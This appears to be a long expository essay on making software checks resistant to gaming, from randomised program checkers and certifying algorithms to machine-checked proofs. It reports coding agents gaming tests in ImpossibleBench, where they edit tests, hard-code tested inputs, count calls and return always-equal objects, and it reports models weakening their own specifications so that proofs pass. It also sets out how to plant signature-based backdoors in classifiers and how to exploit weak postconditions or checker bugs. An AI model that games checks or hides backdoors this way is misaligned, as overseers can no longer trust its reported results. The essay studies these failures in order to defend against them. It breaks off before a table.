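The mathematics gives a range for how many submissions a hidden test suite can safely accept in the worst case. Suppose a suite has 4,000 independent yes-or-no tests, its owner can tolerate a false gain of 5 percentage points, and each submission reveals one bit. A bound proved by Gallego guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the false gain stays within that tolerance for the first 23 submissions. The majority-vote attack exceeds it after about 200. Both numbers scale with the number of tests and with the square of the tolerated gain, except that a fixed amount is subtracted from the guaranteed number. With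 100 tests, there is no guarantee even for the first submission, because luck alone can produce a 5-point error.

How long a test suite stays informative should depend more on who is submitting than on the number of submissions. For authors who are trying to do the task and see only a total score, a suite of 10,000 or more varied tests should remain informative through tens of thousands of submissions, as Kaggle's public sets did. When a search or training process selects purely for the score, the suite should stop being informative much sooner, in the worst case after far fewer submissions than it has tests. Reporting which tests failed would shorten this period further, because one submission can then reveal up to one bit per test. The suite's owner can check whether it is still informative by drawing new tests from the same source and comparing pass rates on the old and new tests. The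 gap should grow with the number of scored attempts and appear first on tasks the author can't do.

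## Randomised program checkers: tests that hold against any author

A hidden test suite becomes less reliable with use because every submission faces the same tests. Drawing new tests for each submission would prevent that, but someone would have to know the right answer to every new test. For some problems, though, a short program can judge any answer without solving the problem itself. Users can then run this checker on the answers the submitted program gives in real use, instead of testing the program beforehand on a sample of inputs.

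### Checking the answer instead of the program

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, started the theory of these checks. A *program checker* for a problem receives a program P, an input and a number *k* that sets the level of confidence. It may run P on that input and on any others it generates. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's original definition, which sets two conditions for every program P that always halts:

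- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.
- If P's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

If P is right on this input but wrong on others, either output is acceptable.

Because the conditions apply to every program, a checker is resistant in the sense defined at the start, with ε equal to 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. This holds whether P came from a careful engineer, a blind search or someone who had studied the checker. The property is narrower than usual, though, because it is the correctness of one answer and not of the whole program. Rubinfeld (1996), in *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel*, stresses that the probabilities come from the checker's own random bits and not from any assumption about which inputs are likely.

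These conditions alone would allow a useless checker that solves the problem with a correct program and compares the answers. Anyone with such a program would not need P, and a second program for the same job may well contain the same mistakes. Blum therefore also wanted the checker to be faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time its calls to P take. Rubinfeld describes this as forcing the checker to be "quantifiably different" from a solution. The leap-year function has no useful checker in this sense, because computing the answer takes only a few divisions.

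A 1988 research grant abstract on Grantome gives graph isomorphism as an example. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. When a program answers "yes" and supplies the relabelling, anyone can confirm it. To check a "no", the checker tosses a coin to pick G or H, relabels that graph's points at random, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin picked G. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph contains no information about the coin, so the program's answer matches the coin only half the time. The chance that a wrong "no" passes 20 rounds is about one in a million.

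### Freivalds' check

The simplest checker of this kind predates the definition. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check the product of two square matrices, or grids of numbers. Suppose a program receives A and B and returns C as their product. The checker picks a vector *x*, a column of random zeros and ones, and computes A(B*x*) and C*x*. If the results differ, C is wrong.

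Here is a small case:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. With *x* = (0, 1), A(B*x*) is (22, 50) and C*x* is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. With *x* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the check misses it. The check catches the error for two of the four possible vectors.

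At least half of the vectors expose any error, whatever it is. Let X = AB − C. If C is wrong, X has a nonzero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. Fix all the random bits except *x<sub>j</sub>*. Changing *x<sub>j</sub>* from 0 to 1 changes the *i*th entry of X*x* by that nonzero amount, so the entry can't be zero both times. At least one of the two values of *x<sub>j</sub>* therefore reveals the error, and each has probability one half. With *k* independent vectors,

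$$\Pr[\text{a wrong } C \text{ passes}] \le 2^{-k}.$$

Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, counts three products of a matrix and a vector per round of the check, or three million multiplications. Twenty rounds take 60 million, about a seventeenth of the work, and miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. It also grows if the checker draws the entries of *x* from 2<sup>20</sup> different numbers instead of two, because the same argument then gives the same error bound after one round, though the multiplications involve larger numbers.

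All this assumes exact arithmetic. When computers round their results, a correct product can fail the comparison by a tiny amount. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, which means an author can hide small errors. Mascagni, Ji and Li developed a variant that uses vectors of normally distributed random numbers, designed for hardware that makes occasional errors.

### When the author knows the random vector

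The bound holds for any wrong C that the author fixes before the checker draws *x*. If the author knows *x* first, the bound fails completely. Suppose the author of the small example knows that *x* will be (1, 1). Then A(B*x*) is (41, 93), and this matrix passes:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}41&0\\93&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Like the leap-year lookup table, it contains only what the test needs. For the 1,000 by 1,000 matrices with 20 known vectors, the author needs to fill in at most 20 columns (possibly with fractions) and can leave the other 980 at zero. This takes about 4% of the work of actually multiplying the matrices.

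The verifier's source code can be public, as long as the verifier makes its random choices after the answer is fixed and the author can't predict them. If it starts its random number generator from a constant, as programmers often do to make results repeatable, the author can work out which vectors it will use. Wasserman and Blum's *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* proposes generating random bits before run time and storing them, to make checkers fast enough for real-time systems. That is reasonable against accidental bugs, which don't depend on the stored bits, but not against an author who can read them.

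Fresh randomness also keeps the check from losing its value with repeated use, as hidden test suites do. An author can learn nothing about the next vector from past results, so repeated submissions give only extra attempts. With 20 rounds, the chance that any of 1,000 wrong products passes is at most 0.1%, and 40 rounds give the same bound for a billion wrong products.

Checkers that call the program again need one more precaution. Kompella and Adleman's checker is for modular exponentiation, which means finding the remainder when *a<sup>b</sup>* is divided by *m*, the central computation in RSA encryption. It first tests whether the program is right for most exponents. Then it picks a random exponent *f* and checks that the program's answers for *b*, *f* and *b* + *f* satisfy the identity

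$$a^{b}\cdot a^{f} = a^{b+f}.$$

If the answer for *b* is wrong and the other two are right, the program fails the check. But the definition treats P as a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same input. A program that remembers earlier calls could pass the first stage by answering correctly, then multiply its answers for *b* and *b* + *f* by the same wrong factor, and the identity would still hold. To prevent this, the checker must run each call in a fresh copy of the program with no access to the others. Freivalds' check avoids the problem because it never calls the program again.

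### Programs that supply evidence

For many problems, the answer alone gives a checker too little to work with. If a program reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, two divisions confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but not that no larger number does. A *certifying algorithm* also outputs a *witness*, which is evidence that this particular answer is correct. In this case the witness is the pair 4 and −5, because

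$$4\cdot 252 - 5\cdot 198 = 18.$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, so it can't be larger than 18. Users need to understand only this argument, not the algorithm that found 4 and −5 or why such a pair always exists.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the modern use of the method to a bug in LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn helped write. One of its programs decided whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent in a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm had a well-known proof of correctness, but the code contained a mistake that took some days to find.

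LEDA's developers then made the program justify both answers. It outputs a layout for a planar graph, and for a non-planar graph it points out one of two small patterns. Every non-planar graph contains at least one of these patterns, and no planar graph contains either. The program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. Another LEDA program, which finds the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a graph, has 280 lines, with 26 for checking. McConnell and colleagues insist on simple checkers because a bug in the checker would undermine everything else, and they note that it may be feasible to formally prove a checker this short correct.

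No wrong answer has a valid witness, so ε is zero if the checker is correct. These checks need no secrets or random numbers, so they still work when the author can read the checker, knows every input in advance and can try as often as they like. McConnell and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if someone has tampered with the program, since any output that passes is correct.

But the author must not be able to change what the checker reads. A sorting program could overwrite its input with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and return those, so the checker needs its own copy of the original list. It must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input, or an empty list would pass. With both precautions, the malicious sorting function that passed 100 random tests would fail on the first unsorted list a user gave it.

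A witness covers only one answer, so users have to check every answer they rely on. A failed check leaves them without an answer, so an author can still make a program useless whenever they choose. When several answers are correct, the author can also choose which one the program returns. For example, a checker for shortest routes accepts any shortest route, including one that the author prefers because it passes a client's shop.

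### Sampling real use

When no checker exists but people can judge individual outputs, they can freeze the program and judge a random sample of its real work. If the program fails in a fraction *p* of uses, it succeeds in *N* independent uses with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After 3,000 passes without a failure, a user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

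This bound also holds for any author, even one who knows how the sampling works, as long as the author can't change the program after the draw and the program can't detect which uses are in the sample. In terms of resistance, ε is 5% for the property "fails in at most 3/*N* of uses". An author who submits 20 programs with failure rates at that limit has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

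Programs that fail less often can easily pass. One that fails once in a million uses has a 99.7% chance of passing a test of 3,000 uses, and ruling it out would take three million passes. The author can also choose a trigger that would almost never come up by chance, such as a particular 30-digit number in a comment field, and enter it after the sampling is over. The sample correctly measured the failure rate in ordinary use, but the author now controls how often the program fails.

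### Backdoors that no test can find

A tester might search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an author can make this search hopeless. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier, a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The company hides a *backdoor* in it, a way to get any application approved.

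The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme. Whoever holds the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many others. The company builds the backdoor as follows:

1. It generates a pair of keys and puts the public one into the classifier, with code that checks signatures.
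2. The classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier.

The company can now sell small changes to an application that guarantee approval. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. The same construction would work in ordinary software if the input is long enough to hold a signature.

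This limit applies only to black-box testing, since someone who reads the code would see the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain hidden from someone with the complete model and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of neural network. In this version, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Unlike in the first version, anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key.

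According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples can't install a backdoor that is hard to reconstruct. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too, though getting those examples may be difficult. Kaneko's result offers no protection against an author who writes the code directly, because that author isn't limited to labels.

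Checking every output avoids the limit, because nobody has to find the trigger. Suppose a matrix program returns a wrong product whenever its input contains a valid signature. The attacker has to supply such an input to do damage, and Freivalds' check then catches the wrong product with the usual probability. The bank can't protect itself this way, because no formula determines which loans it should approve. Checking outputs also doesn't prevent side effects such as deleting files or sending data elsewhere, so an untrusted program still has to run in isolation.

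### Which tasks have checkers

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory algorithms course. The table lists some tasks with efficient checkers.

| Task | What the program supplies | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | The product | Both sides agree on random vectors |
| Sorting | The sorted list | The order is right and the elements are the same |
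| Shortest routes from one place | A distance for every place | The start is at 0, no road offers a shortcut, and some road accounts for each other distance |
| Largest flow through a network of pipes | The flow, and a set of pipes that separates source from destination | Those pipes can carry no more than the flow |
| Linear programming (the best value under linear constraints) | A solution, and one to a paired "dual" problem | Both satisfy their constraints and give the same value |

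File compression could also have a checker, which would restore each compressed file with a trusted decompressor and compare the result with the original. When a gzip patch broke compression, this check would have exposed the fault at the first bad file.

Other tasks are hard to check efficiently. A priority queue stores items and returns the smallest one. McConnell and colleagues proved that any checker that reports the queue's errors immediately must make roughly as many comparisons as sorting the items would take. A checker that may report errors later adds only a small, constant amount of work per operation, but by then the user may have acted on a wrong answer. McConnell and colleagues also knew of no witness for a minimum cut, the lowest-weight set of connections whose removal splits a network in two.

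It is often hard to check an answer that says something doesn't exist. If a program finds a solution to a set of logical constraints, anyone can check it by substitution, but if it reports that there is no solution, no known kind of short proof can confirm this in every case. Similarly, a checker can easily confirm that each row a database returns matches the query, but it needs further evidence or its own search through the data to confirm that no matching row is missing.

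Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* showed that in theory every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. But the certificate shows only that a computer ran a given program faithfully, so it is useful to someone who rents a computer from a stranger but not to someone who doubts the program itself.

The largest group of tasks without checkers is those that nobody has specified precisely. Much of the work people give coding agents is like this, such as changing how a web page displays stored data or adding a feature that users have described in a paragraph. A checker can cover parts of such a task, for instance by verifying that the items on an invoice add up to the total, and an author can then game only the rest.

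McConnell and colleagues proved that some kind of witness always exists if the program has a precise specification and someone can prove that the program meets it. The witness consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run that produced the answer. The checker confirms that the proof is valid and that the record matches the program.

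## Machine-checked proofs: what an author can still game

A witness supports a single answer, but a proof that a program meets its specification covers all inputs before anyone runs the program. A short program can check the proof if it is written in a formal language, no matter who wrote it or how they found it.

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an agreed starting point, called an *axiom*, or a statement that follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. One rule allows "Q" after "P" and "if P, then Q". Suppose line 3 is "n is divisible by 400" and line 7 is "if n is divisible by 400, then n is divisible by 4". The checker then accepts "n is divisible by 4" as line 8 by comparing symbols alone. If every line passes and the last line is the author's claim, the claim follows from the axioms.

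Studying the checker doesn't help a dishonest author, because if the axioms are true and the rules are sound, no sequence of permitted steps ends in a false statement. In terms of resistance, ε is zero, and the proof checker doesn't need the random numbers that some program checkers depend on. As with witnesses, there is nothing to keep secret and no need to limit submissions.

In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, authors write short commands that generate a detailed formal proof, and a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks it. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, contrasts this with Dafny and Verus, two languages in which the author adds conditions and hints to the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof. Using a solver is usually less work, but users then have to trust it, and it is far larger than Lean's kernel.

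### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a verifier's acceptance to mean what it says. For a machine-checked proof about software, it has four parts:

- The checker. A fault in the kernel, or in the program that runs it and reports the result, can let a false proof through.
- The formal statement. The proof establishes exactly this statement, which may differ from what people wanted.
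- The assumptions. These include the axioms and any conditions on the outside world, such as a network that delivers each message once. If the assumptions contradict one another, every statement follows from them, including false ones.
- The link from the model to the running code. The proof is about a mathematical model of the program, and the compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware have to behave as the model says.

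### A sorting routine that returns nothing

The formal statement is often the easiest part to exploit. Here is a sorting routine in Dafny, where `ensures` introduces a *postcondition*, which must hold when the routine finishes:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires the result to be in order, meaning that no number is larger than one that comes after it. The routine ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so the condition holds and the proof is valid. A routine that always returned 1, 2, 3 would also pass.

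The missing condition is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

The table shows what each condition excludes when the input is 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In order | Same numbers | Same count of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
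| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows why the postconditions must require each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input. For a list of integers, only one output satisfies both postconditions, so the author can't choose the result. The author can still make the routine extremely slow, because neither postcondition limits running time. If the routine sorts customer records by age instead, the author can also choose the order of customers who are the same age.

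### Where verified software went wrong

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert and ten other compilers. The tool used, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since any disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

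Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the source program and wasn't covered by the proof. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, but a later tool caught the bad instructions. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. CompCert had no reported bugs in the middle stages, which optimise the code, while those stages accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs reported in GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof.

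Csmith's programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the test didn't cover all of C. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later wrote that confidence in CompCert depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

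| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that every program had passed if the solver crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated the condition it was under, so it could never fail |
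| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

The search took more than eight months and specifically included the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of comparable unverified systems, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

The other specification bug is the most relevant to gaming. IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. The omission had done no harm because they had written the feature anyway, but an author who writes only what the proof requires would have left it out.

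Fonseca and colleagues then automated this kind of search. Their tool disables random pieces of the code and reruns the verifier. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. This is mutation testing applied to a specification instead of a test suite. For three of IronFleet's functions, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the feature and still passed.

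The counts show where a hostile author could look for weaknesses, but not how often one would succeed, because nobody in either study was trying to get wrong code accepted. For example, the build tool's fault could also occur when the solver ran out of memory, which an author may be able to cause.

### Models that write code with proofs

Language models can now write the code, the specification and the proof. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much the resulting proofs establish. They first used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method in which the model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had proved, for example, that those programs finish, but nothing general about whether their answers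 are right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from a separate specification, though a postcondition can be meaningful without one.

The model may not have been cheating, since the example in its prompt also had no postcondition and listed expected outputs in a form that Dafny assumes instead of proving. Someone who saw only the 99.1% would still have been badly misled.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which translates Dafny code into Rust and rejects any component whose postconditions don't use the specification. The table compares the two methods, each with its own tests.

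| | Published method, HumanEval | VCG, basic Rust tasks | VCG, contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully accepted by the verifier | 1,625 (99%) | 1,080 (52%) | 1,545 (22%) |
| Accepted, but failed tests | At least 355 (22%) | 124 (11%) | 229 (15%) |

Incomplete specifications are a plausible cause of many of the failures in the last row, though some may come from the translation or from faulty tests. For the contest problems, Vempaty and colleagues also checked the specifications directly. One check, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a runnable program and tests whether that program accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 programs that had a complete proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the checks on their specifications, so the code was often right even when its specification was wrong.

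Those 535 are 7.8% of all attempts. The best earlier result on these problems was 5.5%, by GPT-5.5, with a different budget and procedure. Stronger models have since come out and probably succeed more often. But a higher success rate wouldn't by itself mean better specifications, because the published method already succeeded 99.1% of the time by the verifier's count.

### Missing proofs and false assumptions

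Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare any statement to be an axiom, so a benchmark has to rule out both. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives the model a file with marked gaps and asks for text to fill them, which leaves the given specification in place. Its instructions allow `sorry` in early drafts but forbid it in the final answer, along with new axioms and several other ways around the proof. An author can ignore instructions, so the result also needs a mechanical check. AxDafny, a system that Vempaty and colleagues describe, searches for such bypasses and for missing or trivially true postconditions, and uses a language model to look for other tricks.

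Two Lean projects on P versus NP show why a proof without `sorry` isn't enough. That problem, still open, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* presents a "machine-verified" proof that the answer is no. It contains no `sorry` but adds two axioms, so even if Lean accepts every step, the proof shows only that the answer follows from those axioms. Mintpath describes them as established results, but a small error in formalizing one could make it false. Reservoir's *P vs NP* describes another project, whose developers used Lean to show that several assumptions behind their earlier approach lead to a contradiction. Any conclusion could therefore have been validly derived from those assumptions.

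A proof checker can check an untrusted proof against a list of permitted axioms. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes an independent Lean proof checker that lets users set such a list.

### Faults in the checker

Checkers have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs, either of which could make the kernel accept any statement as proved. Exploiting the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, required running the author's own code in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, this bug didn't affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

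Ramana Kumar used the second bug, with AI assistance, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the underlying fault, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Until such a bug is fixed, ε is 1 against any author who knows about it.

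A second checker helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. The release notes of Lean (2026) recommend nanoda, which didn't share the fault. But Kumar had also shown that one proof could exploit both the kernel's fault and a different fault in nanoda. Two checkers rarely fail together by accident, but an author can search for a fault in each and write a proof that exploits both. Users therefore have to keep both programs up to date.

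Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in a low-level function for handling text. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Models make such faults easier to find, both for attackers and for the people who maintain the checkers.

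### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and published a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It says that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>. OpenAI's algorithm handles conditions of any fixed length. With *n* variables and *m* conditions, it takes time

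$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\cdot 2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The second exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, so the hypothesis is false. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes it.

Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to consider the hypothesis dead, though he hadn't verified the proof. By then, Anthropic had released its own refutation and two researchers had posted simpler proofs, so the Lean proof wasn't the only evidence.

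A reader has to check both the proof and the statement it proves. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien set aside the proof's correctness and read the statement that Lean had checked. It correctly stated the intended result, with the weaker bound. Lean can check the proof's steps and a person can check the statement, and neither check requires trust in OpenAI or its model.

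OpenAI is more confident in its model's results when Lean has checked the proofs. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an earlier collection of papers by an unreleased OpenAI model, only some of which have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

*Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) quotes Anthropic's paper on its refutation as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof, reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. The Lean kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote or reviewed the proof. The comparison matters to someone who reads only the printed paper, because Lean checked the Lean proof, not the printed one.

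A true theorem can still be the wrong specification. Szeider calculated that the algorithm that attains OpenAI's announced bound tries every possibility on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and conditions. No computer could store an input that large. The theorem answers the mathematicians' question, but a company that used it as the specification for a faster 3-SAT program would gain nothing.

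### Short statements and long specifications

Reading a mathematical statement takes much less work than reading its proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation into Lean for one release of ten results means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The definitions behind the statements need checking too. For a theorem about 3-SAT, the definition of running time matters most, since counting an exhaustive search as one step would make the theorem trivial. But there are few such definitions, and specialists have used them for decades and agree on what they mean.

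A large application has many more requirements, and often nobody has written them down. A bank's payment system has to handle repeated requests, lost connections, refunds, changes in the law and thousands of other cases. Suppose each of *N* requirements independently has a probability *q* of being missing or wrong in the specification. The chance that the specification is entirely right is

$$(1-q)^N.$$

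With *q* at 1%, this is 95% for five requirements and 0.7% for 500. Real errors aren't independent, but the gap is still large. An author who only wants the proof to pass can exploit any missing requirement.

The problem gets worse when the model also writes the specification. Any program that meets a strong specification also meets a weaker one, so weakening the specification can only make more programs acceptable. If a model may revise both the program and the specification until the verifier accepts, the process favours weak specifications even without intent to cheat. Before VCG had its extra check, an internal audit found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted had no postcondition that used the specification. In one example from that audit, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the code returned zero.

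The simplest remedy is for someone else to set the specification before the model starts on the code and the proof. *VERINA* (2025), a Lean benchmark, makes this possible by testing specification, code and proof separately, with human-verified reference examples. If a model has to draft the specification, reviewers can run it on correct and incorrect outputs, as Post2Exe does, or disable parts of the code to see whether the proof still passes. These checks are also tests and can miss errors, so the model shouldn't see the incorrect outputs in advance. Someone also has to read the specification and look for what it leaves out, such as the missing second line in the sorting example.

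## Coding agents that can read their tests

Most software comes without a proof of correctness, and a coding agent usually finds the tests it must pass in the same folder as the code. It can read and run these tests, and often edit them. GenProg, by contrast, was meant to receive only its test score. Several experiments since October 2025 have measured what agents do with this extra access. Gaming is hard to detect because a program that passes the tests may simply be correct.

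### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. In the leap-year example, it would change the test for 1900 to expect true. A function that follows the calendar would then fail, and any function that passed would have to contain something false, such as a special case for 1900. The paper also includes a contradictory version of each task, which keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one. No function that always gives the same answer for 1900 can pass both.

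They had Claude Sonnet 4 make such changes to 349 SWE-bench tasks and to 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For SWE-bench, they kept a changed test only if the project's own fix failed it. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

When the tests for a SWE-bench task contained one wrong value, so that a model could pass only by cheating, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The rate was 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on contest problems. Tools may explain part of the difference, because agents had them for the SWE-bench tasks but not for the contest problems, and most models cheated more when they had tools. These rates date from October 2025,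 and newer models have since replaced all five.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods:

- editing the tests;
- writing special cases for the tested inputs;
- counting calls, so that the same input gives a different answer the second time;
- returning an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects.

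The appendix to *ImpossibleBench* describes GPT-5's attempt at one such task, from Django. The altered test required an error code to equal two different strings at once. GPT-5 first wrote a correct solution, and it identified the contradiction in its written reasoning. After five failed submissions, it wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to every string, and all the tests passed.

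Small changes to the set-up had large effects. The table shows cheating rates on the contradictory tasks.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a loose prompt to the strictest one (contest problems) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| From a loose prompt to the strictest one (contest problems) | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Adding a way to stop and call for a person (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
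| Adding a way to stop and call for a person (SWE-bench) | o3 | 49% | 12% |

All the prompts forbade editing the tests. The loosest also asked the agent to pass all of them, but both models' rates stayed above 85% without that request. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape the code around it. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting the agent call for a person lowered the rate much less for Opus 4.1 than for GPT-5.

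Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' honest performance and stopped them from editing the tests, which helped most with Opus 4.1. Agents could still write special cases for the tests or return objects that compare equal to everything.

Hiding tests prevents an agent from copying the expected values, but it does not make weak tests stronger. Hiding succeeds when a test expects an arbitrary wrong value, because an agent can hardly guess a value it has never seen. An ordinary faulty patch, however, can pass a weak test by accident even when the test is hidden. This may explain why Ahmed and colleagues found no clear benefit from hiding a generated test and reporting only pass or fail.

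Impossible tasks are also weak evidence of how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly. Some of the "cheating" looks like helpfulness. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected one wrong test, against instructions, and said so in its summary. Many developers would want that correction if they hadn't given the instruction.

### Held-out tests, file checks and a model judge

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) left the tests unchanged in *EVILGENIE*. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each in a folder with a test script and a file of inputs and expected outputs. In its ten minutes, an agent could copy the expected outputs or rewrite the script. They also held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

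The table shows what three agents submitted in November 2025 for the 145 problems whose tests matched the description. A "shortcut" here is a program that works for some inputs and guesses the output for the rest.

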